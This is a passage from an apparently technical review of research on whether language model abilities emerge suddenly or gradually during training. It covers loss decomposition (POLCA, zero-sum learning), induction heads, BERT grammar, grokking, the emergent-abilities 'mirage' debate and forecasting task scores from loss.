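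Differences in measurement could explain why Wang and colleagues found a single drop per token instead. The Pythia models span a factor of more than 300 in size, while Wang's models span a factor of about 12 in computation per token. A token that improves at three widely separated sizes could show only one of those improvements in the narrower range. Fitting a sigmoid would also merge several small improvements into one broad one.

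The Pythia measurements also show which tokens contribute most to the average loss. Losses near zero are by far the most common, especially in larger models, but they add almost nothing to the total. Most of the total comes from tokens with losses of roughly 3.5 to 7 nats, meaning the model gave them a probability between about one in thirty and one in a thousand. The total loss therefore mostly reflects text that the model still predicts badly, and much of that text may be impossible to predict well.

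Michaud and colleagues tried to find skills without choosing them in advance. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model already predicted confidently and grouped those with similar gradients (the parameter changes that alter the loss fastest), much as the forum post on grouped loss suggested. Many groups made sense, including one in which the model had to continue a numbered sequence. Group size fell with rank with an exponent of −1.24, close to the −1.08 their theory predicts, but they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. Their method also assigns each token to only one group, which they consider unrealistic.

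### Splitting the loss by direction

Kangaslahti and colleagues designed POLCA, the clustering method mentioned earlier, to handle tokens that depend on several skills. It splits each change in loss both by example and by direction in the model's parameter space.

During training, all the parameters move at once. That movement can be broken down into components along perpendicular directions, just as a walk north-east can be broken down into a northward and an eastward part. For a small movement, the change in loss on an example is approximately the sum, over all directions, of the slope of its loss in that direction times the distance moved:

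change in loss on x ≈ Σ (slope of the loss on x along b) × (movement along b)

Suppose the parameters move 0.1 units along direction A and 0.2 along direction B, and the loss on some token has a slope of −3 along A and +1 along B. The movement along A lowers the loss by 0.3 nats, and the movement along B raises it by 0.2. An ordinary loss curve shows only the net fall of 0.1 nats.

POLCA adds up these contributions over training to get a curve for each token in each direction. Within each direction, it groups tokens whose curves have similar shapes, so a token can belong to different groups in different directions. Kangaslahti and colleagues choose the directions by regularly computing the one along which the average loss has the strongest curvature, excluding those they already have. They discard directions along which the average loss does not fall. The full method also corrects for curvature,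 but this makes little difference in practice.

They tested it on a 9-million-parameter transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. In 147 + 238 = 385, the model gets the tens digit by adding 4, 3 and the 1 carried from the units. Every output digit requires the skill of adding at its position, and some also require carrying.

Grouping the digits by their ordinary loss curves mostly recovered the positions, because the model learns the four positions at clearly different times. It did not separate the digits that involve a carry from those that don't. The group with the highest share of carries had only 51%, about what sorting by position alone would give, since roughly half of all tens and hundreds digits involve a carry. With POLCA, the best group was 97% carries and contained about 74% of the carries that the method had not set aside as outliers. POLCA can separate carrying from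 the larger effect of position because carrying affects the loss along its own directions.

The total loss in this task levels off after about 1,000 steps. Kangaslahti and colleagues found the point in each group's curve where the rate of improvement changed most sharply. This point came after step 1,000 in 36% of the POLCA groups and in none of the groups based on ordinary loss. They call these later changes hidden breakthroughs.

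However, every curve has a point where its pace changes most, even if the change is slight, so this count shows when groups improve but not how suddenly. The count also depends heavily on the choice of directions. With random directions, carries still made up 90% of the best group, but the share of groups with a hidden breakthrough fell to 3%.

For English, they trained a 40-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and followed the loss on 12,600 tokens. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group of tokens with a simple grammatical description. In one group, the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss fell for noun phrases that rename the noun before them but rose for similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves revealed only one simple skill, completing nouns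 made up of several tokens.

Some of POLCA's curves for single directions change suddenly while the actual loss on the same tokens falls smoothly. These sudden changes are changes in how POLCA divides up the loss, and the model's probability of giving the right answer may still be improving gradually. For predicting jumps in what a model can do, POLCA is therefore more useful for finding which tokens share a skill than as evidence that skills arrive suddenly. A developer could use it to find a group of such tokens and then track their ordinary loss.

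Doing this for a dangerous capability would require much larger experiments. Both models had only three layers, and the method needs frequent checkpoints and compute-intensive calculations of curvature. Kangaslahti and colleagues also knew in advance how to label carries, and their automatic labels for English covered only grammatical patterns. Tokens that reveal software vulnerabilities would probably not share a grammatical pattern.

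### Gains that cancel out

The total loss can also hide learning because the model gets worse on some tokens while it improves on others. For each direction, Kangaslahti and colleagues discarded the tokens whose loss rose along it. On average, this removed 47% of the tokens in the addition task and 53% in English, even though they kept only directions that lowered the average loss.

In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) measured this offsetting in models with 14 million to 472 million parameters. They wanted to explain an early bend in the loss curve, which they call loss deceleration. In the largest model, the bend came after about 4,600 of 262,144 steps. Each doubling of training lowered the loss by about 15% before the bend and by about 2.4% after it.

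Improvement can slow down because individual tokens change less or because their changes cancel out. To separate the two, Mircea and colleagues defined

D = 1 − |Σ Δℓᵢ| / Σ |Δℓᵢ|

where Δℓᵢ is the change in loss on token i between two checkpoints. D is 0 if every token moves in the same direction, and 1 if the gains and losses cancel exactly. If one token improves by 3 nats and another gets worse by 2, D is 0.8.

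Around the bend, D rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, while the average size of a token's change fell from 0.75 to 0.5 nats. The smaller changes account for a 1.5-fold slowdown and the extra cancellation for a tenfold one. The paper calls this cancellation zero-sum learning and attributes it to gradients that increasingly oppose one another, so that a parameter change that helps with some tokens harms others. After the bend, larger models had less cancellation, which helps explain why their loss continues to fall faster.

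This does not fit well with a picture in which the loss on each token stays flat, drops once and then stays flat again. Between checkpoints a doubling of training apart, the loss on the average token still changed by half a nat, which is more than half of the median drop in Wang and colleagues' fits. The models and text differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the loss on a token keeps changing and that the single drop is its largest change.

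Cancellation also weakens the d/p bound, which is strictest when loss on the rest of the text does not rise. If the average absolute change per token is 0.5 nats and D is 0.95, the total loss falls by only 0.025 nats over a doubling of training. If no token got worse, a skill whose loss fell by 2 nats per token in that time could make up at most 1.25% of tokens. But these figures imply decreases in loss of about 0.26 nats and increases of about 0.24, averaged over all tokens. If all the decreases were in one skill, it could improve by 2 nats per token while making up as much as 13% of tokens.

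That is an extreme case, and some of the movement is probably fluctuation. Mircea and colleagues kept the learning rate high throughout, without the final reduction that normally dampens fluctuation, and they found less cancellation when comparing checkpoints further apart. Random movement on single tokens also largely averages out over a group. If each of 8,400 tokens moved independently by about half a nat, their average would typically shift by less than 0.01 nats, so a 3-nat improvement in the skill they share would still stand out.

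## Single abilities followed through one training run

An improvement like that is visible only if you already know which tokens to average. Several teams have therefore chosen one ability, written a test for it and run it on many copies of the same model saved during training.

### Induction heads

The best-documented case is the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed this ability through the training of 34 transformers at Anthropic, the largest with 13 billion parameters.

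A transformer processes text in layers, and each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that attaches to each token a record of the token before it. Suppose the tokenizer splits the name "Dursleys" into "D", "urs" and "leys". When "urs" appears in a story for the second time, the induction head finds the earlier token whose record contains "urs", which is "leys", and raises the probability that "leys" comes next. This procedure works even on random tokens, and the team identifies induction heads by testing heads on repeated random sequences. A standard model with only one layer can't form induction heads, because the two heads have to be in different layers.

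Olsson and colleagues measure in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. A larger difference means the model gains more from the extra text. The difference stays below 0.15 nats at first, rises to about 0.4 nats between 2.5 billion and 5 billion training tokens, and then barely changes for the rest of training. Induction heads form during this rise, which happens about 1% to 2% of the way through training for the large models. The final difference is nearly the same for a two-layer model as for the largest one, which surprised the team.

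The change leaves a small bump in the total loss curve, the only stretch where the decline speeds up instead of slowing down. The score gives a rough estimate of the bump's size. The models read up to 8,192 tokens at a time, so about 94% of positions come after the 500th. If the loss fell by a quarter of a nat at all of them, the total loss fell by about 0.24 nats. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, which was fitted to different text, that is nearly a tenth of the total loss at that stage. The bump looks small because the fall is spread over 2.5 billion tokens, at a time when the loss is dropping quickly anyway.

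The bump that Christiano called a small blip is therefore enormous for a single skill. If loss falls by 2 nats on each token that benefits, those tokens make up about 12% of the text. A skill that lowers loss by 3 nats on 1 token in 100,000 would change the overall loss by nearly 8,000 times less than the bump did. Olsson and colleagues say that abilities such as arithmetic would be microscopic on the loss curve.

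The average also hides some predictions that get worse. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the model gets much better at predicting "leys" in "Dursleys". But it gets worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Whether this counts as a jump depends on how often the team saved the model. They saved the small models about every 50 million tokens, and the change in those models took place between roughly one and three billion tokens, so some 40 copies show it in progress. They saved the large models only at each doubling of training steps, so a change that begins at 2.5 billion tokens and ends at 5 billion is usually captured in progress by only one copy.

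The evidence that induction heads cause the improvement is strongest for small models. When the team changed the architecture so that induction heads needed only one layer instead of two, one-layer models acquired the ability and two-layer models acquired it earlier. Disabling induction heads in small models that had only attention layers removed almost all of their in-context learning. The team did not run these experiments on its large models, and acknowledged that some other mechanism might form at the same time as induction heads.

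*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) fills part of this gap. It disabled all the induction heads in trained models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, then tested the models on artificial sequences with a pattern to learn. The two smaller models fell to chance. The largest got much worse but stayed above chance, while disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. This confirms what the heads do in larger models but doesn't show how quickly they formed.

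In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied when induction heads form, using a simplified transformer and a minimal in-context learning task. They proved that training moves the parameters within only 19 dimensions, and found in experiments that three of these account for the appearance of the induction head. In this setting, the induction head appears abruptly, but the time until it appears grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length quadruples the time.

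### Grammar in a masked language model

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, studied grammar in BERT, a model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. They trained it on books and Wikipedia with three random seeds. In every run, the total loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, or 2% to 3% of the planned million.

They tracked one internal measure and one external measure through this drop. First, they checked whether particular attention heads had come to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. They also gave the model pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and counted how often it assigned the grammatical one the higher probability. The internal measure spiked sharply at the start of the drop. Accuracy on the sentence pairs began rising rapidly shortly afterwards, while the loss was still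 falling.

To find out whether the ability depends on the structure, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss that penalized attention between grammatically related words. In other runs they rewarded such attention, or penalized it only for the first 3,000 steps. After 100,000 steps, the results were:

| Treatment of the attention structure | Loss on hidden words | Correct sentence pairs |
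|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

The figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. Guessing would give 50%, so the suppressed models kept about 70% of their advantage over guessing, and the paper concedes that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of what it needs. The penalty also made the models worse at predicting words in general, so part of the damage to grammar may be a side effect. Still, suppression prevented the sudden rise in grammatical ability, which is better evidence of a causal link than the order of events alone.

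In the third row of the table, models with the structure encouraged throughout training had a loss 0.62 higher than ordinary BERT but judged the sentence pairs equally well. This matters for the argument from smooth loss because it shows that two models can have the same grammatical ability at very different total losses.

The timing of the jump also depended on training details. Briefly suppressing the structure made it appear sooner and more strongly. Suppressing it well beyond 6,000 steps, by which time the model had begun to rely on a different strategy, prevented the spike. Chen and colleagues found that the abrupt changes remained when they used continuous measures, so a pass mark in the test did not create them. But they accept that such changes might disappear with better training settings or another architecture.

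Someone watching the internal structure would have had a little warning of the grammatical ability, because the structure formed abruptly and the ability followed within a few thousand steps.

### Progress behind a flat curve

In both of these cases, the loss changed when the ability did. On some artificial tasks, the loss and the accuracy both stay flat for most of training, even though the network gets steadily closer to the solution.

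In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained networks on one parity puzzle at a time. Michaud and colleagues later combined 500 puzzles of this kind into a single task. The network has to find the few digits that matter, and it gets no partial credit, because picking two of three relevant digits does no better than picking none. Most of the networks showed no visible improvement for a long time and then solved the puzzle quickly.

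The network does not seem to find the right combination by trying combinations at random. If it did, some runs would finish very early, but none did in a million trials. The time to a solution also depended mainly on the network's starting parameters and very little on which examples it was trained on.

What happens instead is easiest to follow in an idealized network that the team analysed. Take three relevant digits, written as +1 or −1. The network divides the input into three groups with one relevant digit in each, computes a weighted sum of each group, and multiplies the three sums. All weights start at 1. On average, training leaves the irrelevant weights alone and increases each relevant weight w at a rate equal to the product of the other two. All three grow together, so

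dw/dt = w², which gives w = 1/(1 − t)

in units where the growth runs away at t = 1. The weight reaches 2 after half of the time, 10 after 90% and 100 after 99%. If each group has 10,000 digits, the irrelevant ones add random noise of about 100 to each sum. The answers therefore stay close to guesswork until w is of roughly that size, which happens only in the last few per cent of the time. Barak and colleagues prove the general result that, with three or more relevant digits and large groups, the network spends nearly all the time before it succeeds with an error rate of at least 49%.

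Anyone who tracked w would see it double by the halfway point. For ordinary networks, the team tracked the largest change in any single weight since the start of training, because their theory implied that the first updates already favour the relevant digits slightly. This measure rose steadily through the flat stretch, and it grew differently when they trained the network on noise.

The formula does not require knowing which digits are relevant, so in principle somebody could use it before the network solves the puzzle. It would be much less useful for a language model, which learns thousands of skills at once, because the largest weight change would not show which skill was growing. In two of the designs that Barak and colleagues tried, the error fell steadily from the start, with no plateau.

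### Modular addition and grokking

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 60 + 70 gives 17. A small transformer trained on a limited set of these sums soon memorizes them all but still fails on sums it has not seen. Much later, its performance on unseen sums rises sharply. This delayed jump is called grokking.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that the finished network turns each number into a rotation and combines the rotations. For example, 60 and 70 become 60/113 and 70/113 of a full turn, which together make one full turn and 17/113 of another. The network does this at several speeds of rotation and combines the results.

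Once they knew which speeds the finished network used, they went back to the saved copies and calculated the loss in two new ways. First, they kept only the part of the output that came from those rotations, to measure how well the general method worked by itself. Then they removed that part and calculated the loss on the training sums, to see how much the network still relied on memory. Both measures changed gradually during the plateau. The sharp improvement on unseen sums came when the general method was already in place and training was removing the memorized answers.

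Unlike the measure for parity, this one depends on the solution. Nobody could have calculated it halfway through the first run, because nobody knew which rotations to look for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how neural networks work internally, says that researchers usually study the completed mechanism first and then apply the measure to earlier copies. It also says that they have demonstrated this method most completely in grokking.

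Gradualists and their critics can both cite these results. A model may be learning about a task even when its loss and score on that task aren't improving. But a sudden improvement may come from gradual changes inside the model, and a developer with the right internal measure might be able to predict it. For a dangerous ability, the developer could derive a measure from a smaller model that already has the ability, then track it while training a larger one. This would work only if both models used the same mechanism. Induction heads are encouraging because they form in models of very different sizes.

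It is less clear how well findings about grokking apply to pretraining. The delay arises because the network trains on the same few examples many times, which encourages memorization, whereas Olsson and colleagues' models never trained on the same text twice. The delay also depends on the training settings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites experiments in which researchers produced or eliminated grokking by controlling the size of the network's initial parameters.

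### Facts and first words

*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) studied a task closer to what language models are used for. It followed models as they learned the details of invented people. The models first learned which answers were possible, such as which towns occur as birthplaces. They then stopped improving for a while before connecting particular towns with particular people. If there were 100 equally common birthplaces, a model on this plateau would have a loss of about 4.6 nats on each one and guess right 1% of the time.

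During the plateau, the models were forming the attention circuits needed to look up facts about a person. All such facts depend on those circuits, so the loss on many tokens starts to fall at around the same time, and a whole skill can improve abruptly, not just the prediction of single tokens. The plateau was shorter when the training text mentioned some people much more often than others, as real text does. But the biographies were artificial, and a model trained on ordinary text would presumably form such circuits early, long before it was trained on most of the specialized facts that matter for safety.

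Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, claim to have found a jump in a model trained on natural text that does not show in the loss. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time, using about 1.1 million characters of text and five random seeds. Between epochs 230 and 250 of 600, the model went from producing "y" and "yo" to writing "you", and the average length of its correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters. The variety of its misspellings peaked and then collapsed, and several measures of how evenly the words were spaced also changed at that time.

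The study is weak evidence for a hidden jump. Hong and Hong report that the training and validation losses were smooth, but none of the paper's 15 graphs shows them. Their measures could also make gradual improvement look sudden, because they calculated them from text in which the model, by default, always chose the most probable next character, and they counted a word as correct only if every letter was right. Hong and Hong nevertheless describe the measures as continuous and therefore free of such threshold effects. Other changes in the same run took longer. The number of different correct words, for example, grew quickly from about epoch 250 to 400. Hong and Hong acknowledge that they tested only one architecture and one small dataset, and that other ways of choosing characters might move the transition. They did not examine what changed inside the model.

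### How researchers came to these abilities

Induction heads and BERT's grammar are both abilities that improved quickly during ordinary pretraining, and both improvements were visible in the total loss. They contradict the fourth line of the bounding argument, which says that nobody observes sudden drops in the total loss. In principle, one such case would refute a claim that no ability ever improves suddenly.

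The same cases are of little use for estimating how often this happens, because of how researchers found them. Chris Olah, one of Olsson's co-authors, first noticed the bump in the loss of a two-layer model. The team then looked for the predictions that had changed most during the bump, which led them to in-context learning. A search that starts from a bump in the loss curve will find only abilities that jump and are common enough to affect the total loss. Barak and colleagues chose parity because it is a standard example of a problem that is hard for this kind of training. Nanda and colleagues chose modular addition because others had already seen networks grok it. Even if only 1% of abilities jumped, researchers looking for examples could have found all of these.

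This selection also explains why the clearest jumps in natural text show up in the total loss. The direct demonstrations of hidden jumps come from artificial tasks, such as Michaud and colleagues' 500 parity puzzles, or from tasks that researchers could label exactly, such as the digit carrying identified using POLCA. Given the arithmetic of averages, it is reasonable to infer that rarer skills in natural text also jump unseen, but nobody in these studies followed a rare skill through the training of a large model.

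Induction heads and BERT's grammar both appeared in the first few per cent of training. Abilities that matter for safety are likely to be rarer and to arrive later. Nam and colleagues' equations and Wang and colleagues' curves imply different answers about how long late improvements take, and these two early examples cannot settle which is right.

To get a better estimate, researchers would have to list the abilities they will test before training begins, without regard to whether anyone expects them to jump, and fix a definition of a jump. They would then test every saved copy of the model for every ability on the list and publish all the curves. If 5 out of 100 abilities jumped, the true rate for abilities of that kind would probably be between about 2% and 11%. The main difficulty would be choosing the abilities. A model cheap enough to save and test hundreds of times would fail at a long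 cyberattack from the first copy to the last, so researchers could not use its training run to learn how quickly models gain that ability.

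## Predicting task scores from loss across models

Researchers can test large finished models on harder tasks than they can give a small model. But each finished model adds only one point to a curve, while a small model tested repeatedly during training can add hundreds. The dispute over "emergent abilities" began with curves that had one point per finished model.

### GPT-3 learns to add

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, point out that a model's loss improves predictably as developers spend more on training, while particular abilities can appear abruptly. They compare the loss to a seasonal average and a single ability to one day's weather. In one of their examples, GPT-3 models were tested on adding two three-digit numbers. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter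 model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%.

Scores followed a similar pattern on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, where guessing gives 25%. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, while the version with 280 billion parameters scored 60%.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so it can't be predicted just by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. The paper lists dozens of examples, one of which shows how easily people can misread flat scores. Given one worked example, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested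 training a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, using about eight times GPT-3's training compute.

Charts of these results usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, which makes the rises look steeper than they would on a linear one. Addition accuracy rose from 8% to 80% between the GPT-3 models with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, a thirteenfold increase in size, and OpenAI had no GPT-3 model in between. The rise comes close to this report's definition of a jump, but it doesn't show how quickly addition would have improved in models of intermediate size.

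### The scoring objection

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. As in the twenty-step task, the success rates multiply. If the model gets each of L tokens right with probability p and its errors are independent, the whole answer is correct with probability p^L. For a ten-token answer:

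| Accuracy on each token | Loss on each token, in nats | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 65% | 0.43 | 1.3% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 11% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% |

When accuracy on each token rises from 80% to 95%, the share of exactly correct answers rises from about 11% to 60%. More than two thirds of the fall in loss shown in the table happens before that share reaches 11%.

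Schaeffer and his co-authors tested this explanation on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition with models from the GPT-3 family. The share of exactly correct answers rose sharply with model size. When they instead counted how many tokens they would have to add, delete or replace to correct each answer, the same outputs showed steady improvement.

They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models sometimes got the whole answer right. A short test can easily miss this. If a model succeeds 0.1% of the time, it will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten.

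They then found that more than 92% of the abilities Wei had labelled as emergent on BIG-bench appeared under one of two scores, which count only exact matches or only whether the model's top choice is correct. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 scores and about ten model families to combine, a few sharp rises would probably appear by chance. The team also created jumps in image models' scores, for example by counting an image as correctly reconstructed only when the error fell below a cutoff.

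The same reasoning applies to GPT-3's three-digit sums. Treat each answer as three digits that the model predicts independently (a simplification, since many of the sums have four digits and GPT-3's tokens can cover several):

| GPT-3 version | Exactly correct sums | Implied accuracy on each digit |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 billion parameters | under 1% | under 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

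Scoring by digit turns a tenfold rise between the two largest models into roughly a doubling. It would also have given earlier warning, because the smaller model's 43% is far above the 10% expected from guessing. But a rise from 43% to 93% is still large for neighbouring models, so all-or-nothing scoring exaggerated the jump in addition accuracy but didn't create all of it.

Schaeffer and colleagues' own tests have a similar gap. They could query only four sizes of GPT-3, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. With so few points, calling the improvement "smooth" means little more than that each larger model did better than the one before.

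### What the objection leaves standing

The p^L calculation starts from the loss on the answer's tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues assume, for illustration, that this loss falls as a power law, and cite the scaling laws as support. Those laws describe the total loss, but the loss on arithmetic answers can follow a different curve. The objection therefore supports predicting scores from the loss on a task's answers much more than predicting them from total loss.

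On six emergent BIG-bench tasks, Wei and colleagues had already seen the pattern from the 2022 debate, in which the loss on correct answers improves before the score does. They concluded that scores can hide progress, but that this did not explain why scores jump or make it possible to predict the scale at which they would. A falling task loss is a sign that an ability may emerge, but predicting when also requires knowing how far the loss must fall.

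All-or-nothing scoring is also the right choice for some dangerous abilities. If an attack needs ten correct steps in a row, an attacker who gets eight right still fails. Raising each step's reliability from 80% to 95% makes the attack more than five times as likely to succeed, regardless of which metric researchers use.

Schaeffer made a stronger claim in public than in the paper. He told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper says only that some reported abilities appear to be products of the analysis, and that language models may still have emergent ones. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

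### Loss in place of model size

Size is a poor guide to ability when models are trained on different amounts of text. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) therefore plots task scores against pretraining loss.

One research team trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and architecture. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and were trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. The team tested them on 12 sets of questions after roughly every 43 billion tokens. On every set, scores plotted against loss fell on about the same curve for all three models. A small model late in training and a large model early in training scored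 alike when their losses were equal. Another 28 models, with up to 6 billion parameters, gave the same result.

On eight of the 12 sets, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, C-Eval (a similar exam in Chinese), and two sets of school-level mathematics problems, one in English and one in Chinese. On these four, all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then improved gradually.

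This is the best evidence that total loss can serve as an index of ability, and gradualists can reasonably cite it. It also shows a limit to the index, because someone who had only models with losses above 2.2 would have seen four flat lines and could not have told from them where improvement would begin. Gwern complained in 2021 that forecasters could draw the loss curve without knowing which abilities went with any point on it. Du and colleagues learned that scores on these tasks improve below 2.2 by training models that reached those lower losses.

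If task scores depend only on the loss, a small model with a higher loss can't show how a larger model will score at a lower one. The small model can reach the same loss if its capacity allows, but only by training for longer. So the better the loss predicts task scores, the less a developer can learn about the larger model from experiments that stop at a higher loss.

The threshold did not come from all-or-nothing scoring. Du and colleagues also measured the average probability the model gave to the correct option on MMLU and C-Eval, and it rose above chance at about the same loss. A third measure, the Brier score, improved earlier. It sums the squared differences between the probability the model gave each option and the ideal value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest, so lower is better.

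But a Brier score can improve without the model learning any answers. On four-option questions, a model that is always certain of an arbitrary option scores 1.5 on average. If it instead gives every option a probability of 25%, its score improves to 0.75. Above the loss threshold, the models' scores were never better than 0.75. Schaeffer and his co-authors had reported in 2023 that jumps in the performance of Google's LaMDA models became smooth improvements when measured by Brier score. Some of that improvement could have come from the models becoming less confident in wrong answers.

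Scores rose gradually once loss fell below 2.2, so the threshold marks a late start to improvement rather than a jump. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, lowering the loss from 2.2 to 2.0 takes about 60 times as much compute. If a score rose over that range, a developer who tested after every fourfold increase in compute would have about three intermediate results as warning. This is only a rough illustration, because the formula describes loss on different text, and scores on a harder task might rise faster.

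### Forecasting in two steps

If developers can predict a model's loss, and the loss determines its task score, they can predict the score too. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) lists Meta's Llama 3 team among those who have tried this with the loss on the task itself. Forecasters first use small models to predict how the task loss will fall with compute. They then fit a second curve, from task loss to task score, and use it to convert the larger model's predicted loss into an expected score.

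The second curve, which relates loss to task score, has to be fitted to models that have already begun to succeed at the task. If every existing model fails, the forecaster can predict the loss but has no scores above chance to relate it to. Borrowing the curve from a similar task might help, but the forecaster would have to guess which tasks are similar enough.

Small errors in predicted loss also matter more for long answers. The chance of producing an exact answer is e raised to the power of minus the sum of the loss over its tokens. Suppose a forecaster predicts the task loss as accurately as the Delphi team predicted total loss, with an error of 0.018 nats per token. The predicted chance of success would then be off by a factor of 1.2 for a ten-token answer and a factor of six for a 100-token answer.

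OpenAI forecast GPT-4's success on a set of short programming problems more directly, using models trained with much less compute. It predicted the average logarithm of the success rate, which keeps changing even when successes are rare. OpenAI's report shows a close match for a group of problems that several smaller models had solved often enough for OpenAI to estimate their success rates. This is good evidence that developers can forecast an improvement already under way, but it doesn't test whether they can forecast the first success on a problem that all the smaller models fail.

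### Tasks that follow no clean law

The correlation argument assumes that most task scores move roughly in step with the loss. To see how often they do, Lourie and colleagues went back to 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and others. In the best case, a smooth formula relates the score y to the loss x on some held-out text:

y = a × e^(cx) + b

where a, b and c are constants fitted to each task. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, improved in this predictable way. Scores on the other 28 got worse with scale, changed direction, varied too much to show a clear trend, showed no trend at all, or improved suddenly.

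The remaining 61% includes tasks without sudden improvements, so it measures how often simple forecasts fail rather than how many abilities arrive suddenly. A task may also look trendless because the models tested are too alike. For example, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in a collection of models with a narrow range of losses, but a clearer trend in a collection with a wider range.

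The figure still weakens the correlation argument, because irregular tasks were easy to find among standard tests. The results from Du's team contradict it less than they seem to. Performance improved steadily on eight of their 12 tests, but the other four stayed at chance until the loss fell to 2.2, and a single formula of this kind would not fit those four. Both teams used existing tests that researchers had chosen for other purposes, so we can't infer much about abilities in general from either proportion.

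Small changes in procedure can also change the result. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in both Gadre's study and another project. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores followed a clean curve in one project but rose and fell in the other. Gadre's team used fewer answer options, and the projects also differed in details such as model architecture.

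The relationship between loss and task score also depends on the text used to measure loss. Gadre's team had trained some models on a collection of web pages called C4 and others on a broader collection called RedPajama. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, both groups followed the same curve when Lourie's team measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models seemed much better for a given loss. One likely reason is that the C4 models had seen less code, so their loss on code was high for their level of English. On CoQA, a test of questions asked in conversation, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which group looked better.

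Lourie and colleagues reused data from only two projects and acknowledge that both could share a bias. They also expect better methods might make task scores easier to predict, just as training neural networks became routine once people learned how.

### Probability on the wrong answers

A year after the mirage paper, Schaeffer and a different team identified a further problem with multiple-choice scores (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*). They examined five model families on 12 well-known tests. For each question, they measured how closely the models' results followed their training compute, and repeated this at each stage of the calculation that turns the loss into a score.

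On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log probability that a model gave to the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. That share fell to about 40% when the probability of the correct answer was divided by the total for all the listed options. It fell again when the score counted only whether the correct option had the highest probability of those listed.

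The reason is that a multiple-choice score also depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. If it divides the other 0.6 evenly among three wrong options, each gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. For any given probability on the correct option, the probability on a wrong one varied by several orders of magnitude. This variation does not cancel out over many questions, because moving probability from one wrong option to another affects the score only if one of them is competing with the correct option.

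Schaeffer and colleagues recommended continuous measures such as the Brier score in their 2023 paper, but in their 2024 paper they found that the Brier score does not restore the lost correlation, because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. They suggest that forecasters could model how the probability of each wrong option changes with scale on each question, but leave open whether anyone could extrapolate those trends accurately.

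This weakens the task-specific argument for multiple-choice tests. Open-ended tasks have no short list of wrong options, so this problem doesn't arise when a model writes its own answer. A forecaster then faces the problem raised in the 2022 debate, that many different answers may succeed and most of them aren't in any answer key.

### Equal loss, unequal scores

In the BERT experiments on grammar, some models judged sentences equally well despite quite different losses. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports that models with the same pretraining loss can also differ in task performance. At equal loss, larger models did better than smaller ones, and models trained in the ordinary way did better than models trained adversarially to do worse on tasks. Models also kept improving on tasks after their loss had stopped falling.

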